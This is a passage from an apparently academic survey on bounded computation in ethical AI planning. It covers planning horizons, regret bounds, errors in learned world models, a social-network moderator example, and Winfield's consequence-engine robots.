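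Planning is even harder when the agent can't observe everything that matters, as when a robot is outside a closed door. The standard formal model of this situation is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only clues about the current state. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one.

Stenseke concludes from these results and similar ones about rules, logic and learning that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but the results don't all support this equally. An undecidable problem rules out a machine that handles every case perfectly, while an NP-hard problem rules out only a machine that is both perfect and fast in every case, and only if P ≠ NP. Neither result prevents a machine from choosing very well most of the time, or better than the people who would otherwise decide.

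### Do worst cases matter?

Stenseke acknowledges that complexity classes describe the worst case and that ordinary decisions may be much easier. Choosing from a salad bar with five ingredients, for example, is easy. Many NP-hard problems become hard only when one part of the input grows, and the other parts can grow without adding much work. Conversely, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, although it would be too slow to use on all but the smallest problems.

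Structure in a plan can make the do-no-harm check much faster. Suppose a plan has 40 actions, but only five can affect anything connected with a possible injury. The computer then needs to try 2⁵ = 32 subsets instead of about 1.1 trillion, which is strong evidence that moral checking can be feasible. But this speedup depends on the world model correctly identifying the other 35 actions as irrelevant. If the model wrongly omits the effect of a sixth action, the check is just as quick but can give the wrong answer.

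Storing rules can also reduce computation. Stenseke and Balkenius tested three simulated agents in ten situations, where each action had an unknown value between −40 and +40. The agents learned the values by trying the actions, and their results stabilized after about 100 decisions. The first agent compared every action it had tried and found the best ones. The second took any action with a positive value, which was much faster but led to worse choices. The third made the full comparison once, stored the best action as a rule for that situation, and did as well as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

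That supports the idea that rules can hold the results of earlier prediction. But the world was an easy one for rules, because the same ten situations kept returning, their values never changed, and every result appeared at once. The agents also had to perform bad actions to learn that they were bad. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend such exploration only where no action has a devastating consequence. They also think a self-driving car with good sensors and a lot of training might need only a trivial amount of time to settle a moral dilemma, because most of the work would already have happened in training.

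The objection seems correct but limited. A PSPACE-completeness proof doesn't show that a particular care robot can't plan its afternoon. The proofs do show that no general method lets designers avoid simplifying, so a designer who claims to have avoided it must be relying on some special feature of the task. But they only address how much computation an answer needs and don't establish how much moral value an agent loses by stopping early.

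### An upper limit on the loss

A short calculation puts a limit on the loss from a finite horizon. Suppose that the moral value of each step lies between −u and 0, so u is the worst that can happen in one step. A planner that counts H steps ignores everything from t = H onwards. With a discount factor of γ, the ignored steps can't add up to anything worse than

$$-\frac{\gamma^H u}{1-\gamma}$$

The planner picks the plan that does best over the first H steps, so over those steps that plan does at least as well as the ideal plan. It can fall behind only in the later steps, which the planner ignores, so its regret is at most γᴴu/(1 − γ). This bound assumes that the planner's model is perfect and that the planner finds the best plan over H steps.

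With γ = 0.9 and u = 1, the limit is 8.1 for H = 2 and about 3.5 for H = 10, and it first falls below 0.1 at H = 44. With γ = 0.99, that takes 688 steps. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, there is no limit. A horizon that looks safe under heavy discounting may therefore give no guarantee to someone who thinks an injury next year is as bad as one today.

The limit describes the worst case, as a complexity class does. Most planners with short horizons will lose much less. To find out how much a planner loses, we need a model of a specific situation.

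### Breadth, depth and regret

The example of the moderator deciding whether to sanction a network's connector comes from such a model. Kanwal and colleagues begin with an interaction graph, a network whose nodes are the people or groups that matter morally and whose links show who directly affects whom. Each node has a state, such as how polarized a user is. Its next state depends only on its current state, its neighbours' states and the planner's action. A welfare function U scores the network at each step by adding one term for every node and one for every link. The true moral value of a plan, M*, is the sum of γᵗU over the whole future.

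The planner works with a simpler graph, G. An aggregation map assigns each node of the true graph to a unit of G. Several nodes can share a unit, and the planner must then treat them identically at every step. The breadth b of the planner's graph is its number of units plus its number of links. Depth is the horizon H. The planner chooses the plan that maximises the truncated objective

$$\hat{M}_{G,H}=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,U(s(t))$$

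where s(t) is the state of the network at step t. Moral regret then has an exact definition:

$$R = M^\star(\text{best possible plan}) - M^\star(\text{plan chosen with } G \text{ and } H)$$

Both terms use the full future and the same welfare function. Kanwal and colleagues average the regret over the situations a planner is likely to face. They define "moral progress" as lowering this average without increasing the computing budget, for example by allocating more of the budget to depth in situations where harms come late. The definition of regret has a small gap. The planner chooses actions for only H steps, but M* needs actions forever, so somebody has to specify what the planner does after step H.

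Why can't the planner simply increase both breadth and depth? Kanwal and colleagues suppose that a plan costs

$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

to evaluate. The first term is the cost of storing the graph, and the second is the cost of running it forward. The constants α and β are positive, and p is at least 1. If p = 1, every further step costs the same; if p is larger, later steps cost more than earlier ones. With a total budget of B, the horizon can be no longer than

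$$H \le \left(\frac{B}{\beta b}-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/p}$$

The longest horizon a planner can compute therefore shrinks as the graph grows. When storage takes few resources, doubling the breadth cuts the horizon to about half its length if p = 1 and about 70% if p = 2. A planner that begins to distinguish more people has to use a shorter horizon unless it gets more resources.

### The moderator, step by step

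The example network has two extremists, two moderates and a connector. The extremists are linked to each other, the moderates are linked to each other, and the connector is linked to all four. Polarization starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. The moderator acts once, at t = 0. A sanction sets a user's polarization to 0.2 and resentment to 1, and reduces that user's influence to a tenth. At every later step, a user's polarization becomes 0.9 times a weighted average of the user's own polarization and the neighbours', plus 0.2 times the user's resentment, which falls by 5% a step. The welfare score subtracts both the average squared polarization and a tenth of the average squared difference across links. The discount factor is 0.9.

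Working through these equations gives the following scores. The running totals are discounted.

| Step t | Score at t: extremists only | Score at t: connector too | Total so far: extremists only | Total so far: connector too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.105 | −0.025 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −0.213 | −0.070 | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.093 | −0.109 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.077 | −0.134 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
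| 4 | −0.065 | −0.147 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −0.057 | −0.151 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| 6 | −0.050 | −0.149 | −0.53 | −0.54 |

The calculation shows that the paper's scores for H = 2 and H = 10 each omit the last step in its formula for the truncated objective. Under the formula, H = 2 covers t = 0, 1 and 2, but the published scores, −0.088 with the connector and −0.297 without, are the totals for t = 0 and t = 1 only. Adding t = 2 gives about −0.177 and −0.372. The scores for H = 10 likewise cover ten steps instead of eleven. The rankings don't change, so this matters only to someone trying to reproduce the numbers. In what follows, H is the number of steps counted.

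Planners with H of 6 or less sanction the connector, which gives a regret of about 0.32 over the whole future compared with sanctioning the extremists alone. Doing nothing is worse than either, at −1.348. The general bound on regret is much looser than the actual loss. With H = 2 it allows a regret of up to 1.2, and it would take 48 steps to guarantee a regret below 0.01, although seven steps are enough to choose correctly here.

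Kanwal and colleagues attribute the reversal to resentment that spreads from the connector through the whole network. In their equations, however, only the extremists are worse off during the steps that decide the result. At t = 6, sanctioning the connector leaves the moderates less polarized, at about 0.04 against 0.12, but the extremists more polarized, at 0.57 against 0.31. An unsanctioned connector stays in touch with the moderates and has ten times the influence of a sanctioned user, so it reduces the extremists' polarization. A sanctioned connector can't do this, and the three resentful users mostly influence one another. The moderates become worse off under the harsher policy only from about t = 17, when discounting has reduced the weight of each step to about a sixth. The verdict therefore depends on a welfare function that counts an extremist's polarization as much as a moderate's.

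Merging users in the planner's graph can be harmless or do serious harm, depending on which users share a unit. The planner loses nothing if the two extremists share one unit, the two moderates share another and the connector has its own, because the users in each pair start alike and have the same links. But if the connector shares a unit with the extremists, the planner loses 0.32 at any depth.

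An invented budget of 44 shows how breadth trades off against depth. Not counting links inside a unit, the full graph has a breadth of 11 (five users and six links), the three-unit graph has 5, and the two-unit graph has 3. If α, β and p all equal 1, the planner can look ahead 3 steps with the full graph, 7 with three units and 13 with two. Only the three-unit planner makes the right choice. The full-graph planner stops before the backlash has outweighed the early gains, and the two-unit planner looks far beyond that point but can't act on what it finds. If p = 2, none of the graphs allows more than 3 steps on the same budget, and 7 steps with three units would require a budget of 250.

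These planners have the same values but would still disagree about the connector. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that some moral disagreement between people arises the same way. The example shows that this could happen but gives no evidence of how often it does.

### What the model takes for granted

Kanwal and colleagues compare only three of the 32 possible sets of users to sanction, and their moderator decides only once. A real moderator would notice the backlash after a few steps and could lift the sanction, which might recover part of the loss. The ability to correct a mistake is often more useful than foreseeing it, but it doesn't help when the harm is irreversible.

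The assumption that the planner knows the true dynamics matters more. In practice a system has to learn them, and small errors can build up over a long rollout, so a longer horizon may make its choices worse. This effect can't appear in the model, where every extra step adds correct information.

Kanwal and colleagues also treat the coarse planner too favorably. In their definitions, merging users restricts the planner's actions, but the states still evolve by the true dynamics. The planner with two units therefore exactly predicts the effect of sanctioning all three users. That prediction requires running the full five-user network, yet their accounting of computation counts only the small graph. A planner that saved the computation would predict from the merged units, so its forecasts could also be wrong. The 0.32 measures only the loss from being unable to treat merged users differently.

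The formula for computation leaves out most of the difficulty that complexity theory describes. It counts the computation needed to run plans forward but assumes that the search among them grows no faster than a power of H. Kanwal and colleagues say that this can hold when interactions are sufficiently local, but that in the worst case the number of plans to compare grows exponentially. Suppose the moderator could choose a new set of users to sanction at each of seven steps. There would be 32⁷, or about 34 billion, possible plans with five separate users, and 8⁷, or about 2 million, if the users were merged into three units. Merging users may therefore save far more computation than the formula suggests, which makes it more tempting. More computing power may also add very little depth, because if every further step multiplies the number of plans by 32, a computer 32 times as fast can look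 only one step further ahead.

The supposedly true moral value also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, sanctioning the connector is a short-sighted mistake. But if γ is about 0.78 or lower, the same policy is the best of the three over the whole future, and a planner that looked only two steps ahead would have chosen correctly. Anyone who uses the model to call a planner short-sighted has therefore already decided how much the later harm should count.

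Kanwal and colleagues extend the framework to ethical theories, which they describe as different ways of using limited computation. Utilitarianism uses it to consider as many people as possible. Contractualism, which asks whether a policy is justifiable to each person it affects, uses it to consider a few people in depth. Deontology reduces search by excluding forbidden plans in advance, care ethics concentrates on a close network of relationships, and virtue ethics relies on trained habits with no lookahead. Kanwal and colleagues call the mapping "caricatured", but it helps explain why a theory that suits a family decision may be unworkable for a national budget.

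In the model, utilitarianism and contractualism can disagree even if computing is free, because utilitarianism ranks policies by total welfare and contractualism ranks them by the welfare of the person who does worst. Suppose a utilitarian and a contractualist both correctly predict that one policy will give the only two people affected 10 and 1, and that another will give each of them 5. The utilitarian prefers the unequal policy because its total is 11 rather than 10, while the contractualist prefers the equal one because the person who does worst gets 5 rather than 1.

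## Tests of planning methods: when looking further ahead helps and when it hurts

Unlike Kanwal and colleagues' moderator, most planners have to learn their world models from data, and their forecasts become less reliable further into the future. How far ahead such a planner should look depends on how much it misses by stopping early and how quickly its forecasts lose accuracy.

### What lies beyond the horizon

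A planner with a perfect model that stops after H steps (truncation) loses at most γᴴu/(1 − γ), where u is the most that one step can matter. The whole future is worth at most u/(1 − γ), so the planner ignores up to a fraction γᴴ of the maximum total. With H = 10, that fraction is about 35% at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99. The planner loses nothing if everything important happens in the first ten steps.

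A planner with a fixed horizon can also put off a harm until it falls beyond that horizon and is left out of the plan's score. The computer scientist Hans Berliner described this in 1973 and called it the horizon effect. Chess programs of the time searched lines of play to a limited depth and then scored the position, largely by counting pieces. If a program was bound to lose a piece, it could force a delay that moved the loss past the search depth, so the score didn't include it.

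Suppose a chess program's bishop, worth three pawns, is trapped, and the program searches three moves ahead (its own, the reply, and its own again). If it makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop and the score is −3. If it offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the search ends before the bishop is captured and the score is −1. So the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may give up another pawn for the same reason.

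The disinfecting robot's fumes took effect after its horizon only by chance. The chess program, by contrast, compares many plans and selects those that delay the loss past its horizon, because they score best. Any planner with a fixed horizon and a way to delay losses could do the same. If a planner schedules lift repairs and counts only accidents in the next thirty days, it will prefer a cheap patch that fails on day 31 to a proper repair.

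Searching a little deeper only moves the problem to the new horizon. Chess programmers instead use quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth while captures are pending and scores a position only once it has settled.

Searching deeper can lead a program to choose worse moves even without delaying tactics. Around 1980, Dana Nau proved that in a large class of game trees, a program that searches deeper becomes less likely to choose correctly, unless it reaches the end of the game. This happens because the program's scores for positions contain errors. Suppose a program misjudges 10% of positions, independently of one another, and a player has two moves that both lose. The chance that at least one looks like a win is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Taking the best of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high, and over many levels this can outweigh the benefit of looking deeper.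 The problem mostly doesn't arise in ordinary chess, because neighbouring positions resemble each other and a program tends to misjudge them in the same direction.

### How small errors compound

A planner with a learned model makes errors in predicting outcomes as well as in judging how good they are. Let e be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in any one step. After t steps, the chance that a rollout has diverged from what would really happen is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. With e = 5%, this bound is 40% after ten steps and 64% after twenty.

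A standard result called the simulation lemma adds up these errors over the whole future. If the model has the rewards right, its estimate of the value of any policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma e u}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The planner can lose up to twice this amount, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. With e = 1% and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 18% of the maximum total. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 198%, which is uninformative because the planner can't lose more than 100%.

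Together with the truncation bound, this reasoning gives a rule for how far to look ahead. Counting the step at t = H removes up to γᴴu from the ignored future but can add up to 2γᴴu(1 − (1 − e)ᴴ) of loss from bad forecasts. The extra step therefore improves the worst case only if the chance that the rollout has gone wrong is below one half. By this rule, the best horizon is 69 steps for e = 1%, 14 for e = 5% and 7 for e = 10%. The discount factor drops out because it shrinks the gain and the loss equally. The rule is for worst cases, so a real planner may do better with a longer or shorter horizon.

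There is a similar bound for coarse models. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman showed in 2016 that if a model merges two states only when every action has nearly the same long-run value in both, to within ε, then planning in the merged model loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2 at γ = 0.9, where the maximum possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 200 but the maximum is only 100, so the same merging carries no guarantee for a planner that gives substantial weight to the distant future. The condition would have forbidden merging the disinfecting robot's rooms, because the value of treating differs by 51 between them. But it protects only what the values include. If a delivery robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, the condition would let its designers merge a corridor containing a child with one containing a trolley, as long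 as both delay the parcel equally.

A feature that seems unimportant can ruin a long forecast. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrates this with a simple video game. A spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves back and forth. Firing a bullet loses 1 point, hitting a target earns 10, and hitting it in the bullseye's column earns 10 more. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the centre, its direction can't be determined from a single image, so the model can't reliably predict its next position. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

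The planner does worse than just missing some bullseyes, because a wrong guess produces an image that the real game would never display. The model has never trained on such images, so its next prediction is worse, and after a few steps it predicts that whole targets will probably vanish. The model is therefore useless for planning, although it has the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its kind. Another model of the same kind makes the same mistakes on real images but recovers from them, and its rollouts remain useful.

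Talvitie's remedy, Hallucinated Replay, runs the game and the model side by side. It feeds the model its own flawed prediction and trains it to output the real next state. Talvitie proved that the error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the planner's loss than one-step error does, provided the world is deterministic and rollouts choose actions without looking at the state. The method fails when outcomes are random. For example, if the real coin lands heads and the model's simulated coin lands tails, the training penalises even a perfect model for predicting that its own coin will stay tails.

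### Why a shorter horizon can win when data are scarce

Looking less far ahead is usually a concession to limited computing power. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found a reason to do it even when computing is free. They separated the discount factor that defines the real objective, γ_eval, from the one that the planner uses, γ. Lowering γ shortens the effective horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Their bound on the planner's loss has two parts:

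$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,u+\frac{2u}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here n is the number of times the system has observed the result of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from undervaluing later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the learned model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ.

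A shorter horizon can work better because it reduces |Π|, the number of policies that could be optimal. At γ = 0 the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so without ties only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal once γ is close enough to 1. With little data, some of these policies look good by chance, and the planner overfits by picking whichever looks best.

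Jiang and colleagues tested planning on 1,000 random Markov decision processes with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor (γ_eval) of 0.99. They gave the planner 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each, had it estimate the rewards and transition probabilities, and compared planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best planning factor averaged between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. That corresponds to looking two or three steps ahead in a problem whose real horizon is about 100 steps.

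Another experiment used RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot collects rocks. The planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of rollouts before each move. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

This is strong evidence that a longer horizon can hurt, but weak evidence about what the horizon should be. The bound is too loose to use for choosing one. For a problem the size of the random MDPs, with u = 1, γ = 0.9, 50 observations of every action in every state and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of over 140, although no policy can lose more than 100. The random MDPs also spread rewards evenly and let each action lead to five of the ten states, so few decisions have large, delayed consequences and a short horizon does little harm.

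Even with a perfect model, the benefit of planning further ahead depends on the structure of the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari bounded the loss for this case using properties of the rewards, the transitions and their interaction. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) extended the analysis to learned models in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. Two of the quantities they use are the difference in value between the best and worst states, and how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If actions don't affect the next state, the planner can safely consider only the immediate reward.

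Lefebvre and Durand also tested systems that can't tell some states apart. They generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one. For each version, they found the discount factor above which the optimal policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as more states were merged, and with a single merged state, γ = 0 was enough to find the optimal policy. They see this as support for using shorter horizons in practice, where systems rarely observe everything.

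A planner whose model merges all states into one gains nothing from looking further ahead, because it can't tell those states apart. With a short horizon, it does as well as any policy available under that model, but it may do much worse than a planner that can distinguish the states. Tests that vary the horizon inside a coarse model can therefore make a short horizon look adequate when a finer model would show that it isn't.

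Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using a learning method without an explicit world model. The highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best with clean sensors, but lower factors could do better when there was a little sensor noise. With a lot of noise, no factor helped.

### Tests of learned world models in 2026

*HaM-World* (2026) presents a learned world model for simulated robots. Its planner proposes 128 sequences of actions, simulates each one, adds a terminal value, and refines its proposals over six rounds. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from what it observes. After training, the researchers changed only the horizon, which is the number of steps the planner simulates. A higher return is better.

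| Task | Return at H = 6 | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at H = 20 | Change from H = 6 to H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Run like a cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

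The paper attributes this pattern to a trade-off between foresight and accuracy. This is plausible, since the model's prediction error in the finger task grew from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after twenty. But the error after twenty steps was even larger in the arm task, at 14.05, and the return there fell by only 16%. The planner also searched the longer plans less thoroughly, because it considered the same number of candidates even though the plans were more than three times as long. This may have contributed to the drop in return, and using more candidates might have reduced it.

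A planner doesn't need accurate scores as long as it ranks the options correctly. *HaM-World* compared its model with an established one, TD-MPC2, on the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. In this test, better prediction did lead to better choices. The new model was more accurate over short rollouts and identified the best plan more often, though still only 33% of the time, against 15% for TD-MPC2.

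Accuracy over a single step is a less reliable guide. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images, on a task in which a dot must travel through two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared the original developers' trained model with two of his own. In the table, an error of 1 means the model's predictions are no more accurate than assuming nothing moves.

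| Model | One-step error | Reached a goal 25 frames ahead | Reached a goal 100 frames ahead in 50 steps | Reached a goal 100 frames ahead in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

More accurate models did better for near goals, but the least accurate of the three did much better for distant ones. With 50 steps to reach a distant goal, the two more accurate models finished 122.5 and 116.6 units away on average, farther than random actions did (111.1). They tended to overshoot. Singh suggests that sharper predictions may push the planner towards extreme actions, but did not test this.

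Three models are too few to establish a general rule. Each came from a single training run, and the two that overshot used three past frames as input while the other used one, which might explain the overshooting. Another of Singh's results shows that a finding from one model may not hold for another. In an experiment he registered in advance, the earlier model reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals in the other room. With the corrected model, the difference was −6 points and not statistically significant. The distant-goal results do show that choosing a world model by its one-step error can select a bad planner. A developer who did so here would have rejected the only model that usually reached distant goals when it had enough time.

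### What an agent's competence reveals about its model

Some systems learn which action to take without an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a system must still have learned how its environment works if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent observes everything. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

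The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know the probability P that pressing a switch opens a door. We tell the agent that it succeeds if it steps left and the door then opens at most k times in a certain number of presses, or if it steps right and the door opens more than k times. A competent agent steps towards whichever outcome is more likely. By varying k and noting where the agent changes its choice, we can estimate P from its behaviour alone, with an error of at most

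$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 if the agent can handle ten sub-goals and 0.075 if it can handle a hundred. This bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the error for an agent that handles a hundred sub-goals could still be 0.015, which is larger than P. A competent agent might therefore not know that an action injures somebody one time in a hundred.

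Richens and colleagues considered agents that are optimal whenever the goal must be reached immediately after the first action. They proved that the behaviour of such an agent puts no limit on any transition probability. For example, if the agent always chooses action A over action B to reach a room, we learn at most that A is no less likely to work than B. The probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Excellent performance on immediate goals is therefore no evidence that a system could foresee anything later, which matters for proposals to make systems safer by training them only on short-horizon tasks. Such a system may still have a world model, but we can't infer one from its choices.

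Richens and colleagues tested a version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, can't fully observe their environment, or master a narrower range of goals. Randomness weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, goals with 99 sub-goals now limit the error to about 0.12, and the result requires δ to be below one half.

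Neither theorem shows that an agent uses what it has learned to avoid harm. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could behave as if it knew exactly how often a switch opens a door and still hit someone with the door because its goal didn't include that person's safety.

### Remedies that act on the horizon

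A terminal value can replace many steps of lookahead. If it estimates the value of the remaining future to within ε, and the planner acts well afterwards, a choice made with a perfect model over H steps loses at most 2γᴴε. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and u = 1, a planner that stops without a terminal value could lose up to 90. An estimate accurate to within 5 reduces the maximum loss to about 9.

In the moderator example, sanctioning the connector scores better by 0.209 over the first two steps, but sparing the connector scores better by 0.530 after that. A planner with H = 2 would therefore choose correctly if its terminal value captured 40% of that later difference. The terminal value would have to include resentment, because the network is less polarized after two steps under the harsher policy, and an estimate based on polarization alone would make the planner favour the wrong choice even more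 strongly. *HaM-World*'s planner kept its learned terminal value at every horizon tested, so its good results at six steps don't mean that six steps of foresight are enough without one.

Short rollouts limit how far errors can compound. In 2019, Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, which starts short simulated rollouts from states the system has visited. On simulated robots, it matched the final performance of the best methods that use no world model, with much less data. Replanning after every action has a similar benefit, since each new observation replaces a predicted state with a real one. *HaM-World*'s planner can therefore control its robots without an accurate forecast twenty steps ahead.

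Designers can also let the horizon vary, as quiescence search does by looking further in unsettled positions. Lefebvre and Durand note that a few states can make a long horizon necessary for a whole problem, and suggest a separate discount factor for each state, though they leave this to future work. The disinfecting robot could look two steps ahead in a corridor and twelve before releasing anything. It would still have to recognise which situations need the longer horizon, so this remedy could also fail if its model is too coarse.

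Jiang and colleagues tested a way to fit the horizon to the available data. They split the recorded data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy on a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held back in turn and chose the discount factor with the best average score. At every amount of data, the chosen factor's loss was close to that of the best fixed factor for that amount, which was not true of any single fixed factor. They warn that a small held-back sample can favour short-sighted policies, because a model built from it contains too little of the world's randomness.

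### From task reward to moral value

These experiments measured points, goals reached or prediction error, not moral quality. The bounds still apply to moral value if a planner can add it up as a number, step by step, and there is a known limit u on how much one step can matter. Severe harms make u large. If the worst step does 50 units of harm instead of 1, as with the disinfecting robot, the bounds proportional to u become 50 times as large.

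Applying the experimental results to moral value requires stronger assumptions, including that harm shows up in the data as readily as reward does. In Jiang and colleagues' random MDPs, every state and action had a reward, so even a short record contained plenty of information about rewards. An accident that happens once in a thousand steps would have about a 61% chance of being missing from their largest data set, which had 500 steps. A model estimated from a record without the accident would predict no accidents at any horizon. Shortening the horizon because data are scarce would not fix this. Even if someone added the accident to the model by hand, a shorter horizon could leave its later consequences out of the plan's evaluation.

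One must also assume that only average results matter. A planning horizon that raises the average return could still leave a few people much worse off, and none of these tests would reveal it.

Finally, the good results with short horizons depend on being able to correct mistakes. If a simulated finger pushes an object the wrong way, the planner can observe the result and push the object back at the next step. The disinfecting robot can't take back the gas once it is released, so its planner has to predict the harm before acting. A horizon of six steps works well for spinning an object but may be far too short for an irreversible action like this.

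## Ethical planners and robots built to predict consequences

Some planners count harm to people directly in their scores, and a few of them run on physical robots.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu described one of the first ethical robots built to predict consequences in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena 2.2 metres by 1.8 metres. Robot A drives towards a goal and has to avoid a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Another e-puck, H, stands in for a person. H can't sense the hole and drives straight at it, but it swerves when something comes close, so A can save it by getting in its way.

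Robot A has a simulator, which Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine, that runs alongside its ordinary controller and steers its choice of action. Every half second, the engine takes the current positions and headings of both robots from a tracking system. It then simulates the next ten seconds for each of about 30 of A's possible actions and rates the danger to each robot. In an example with four actions, a rating of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

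| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision to prevent a fall.

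Computing power limited both how far ahead the engine could look and how many actions it could compare. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to test 30 actions for ten seconds each. Looking twenty seconds ahead would have left only 15 actions. H travelled 0.7 metres in ten seconds, so the engine couldn't detect a danger to H that was further away than 0.7 metres.

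With only one robot to save, A succeeded in every run, although its simulation wrongly assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line. The error shrank as A got closer because the engine restarted from fresh measurements every half second.

### Dithering between two rescues

Winfield and colleagues then added a second proxy human, H2, which started as far from the hole as H did. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. Robot A saved both H and H2 in 3 runs, one in 16, and neither in 14. He says there was clearly time to save one. The videos show A starting towards one robot, then almost immediately turning towards the other, and losing the time it needed to reach either. In one run, the engine detected danger to both at 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds A had missed its chance.

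The problem was that the engine kept no memory from one cycle to the next, so a slight change in the measurements could make A abandon a rescue it had begun. The ten-second horizon was long enough to show that both robots were heading for the hole, and the engine's values were adequate because they scored saving one robot above saving none.

A planner can safely reconsider its plan at any point if its model is exact and covers the whole rescue, because it will only switch to a plan that still saves somebody. Reconsidering becomes a problem when switching has a downside that the model leaves out.

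Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is midway between two points, each four seconds' drive away, and must reach one of them within six seconds to save the robot heading there. The simulation ignores the 1.5 seconds A needs to turn round. A drives towards H for one second. H's point is now three seconds away and H2's is five, with five seconds left, so both rescues look possible, and measurement noise makes A switch to H2. After the turn, only 3.5 seconds remain, which is too little time to reach H2's point. H's point still looks reachable, so A turns back, which leaves two seconds for a three-second drive. A saves neither robot, although each choice was the best one according to the simulation.

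Winfield and colleagues didn't isolate the cause in their own robot, A. Part of A's score rewarded moving towards any robot in danger, which may have drawn it towards two robots at once. The engine also simulated each action as if A would stick to it, although A would choose again about twenty times in the next ten seconds. This is a version of Professor Procrastinate's problem, in which a planner wrongly predicts its own later choices.

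They deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. This is a good reason not to program a preference for one person over another. But a rule that picks one at random and sticks with that choice favors neither person, and it would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots do this when two harms are equal.

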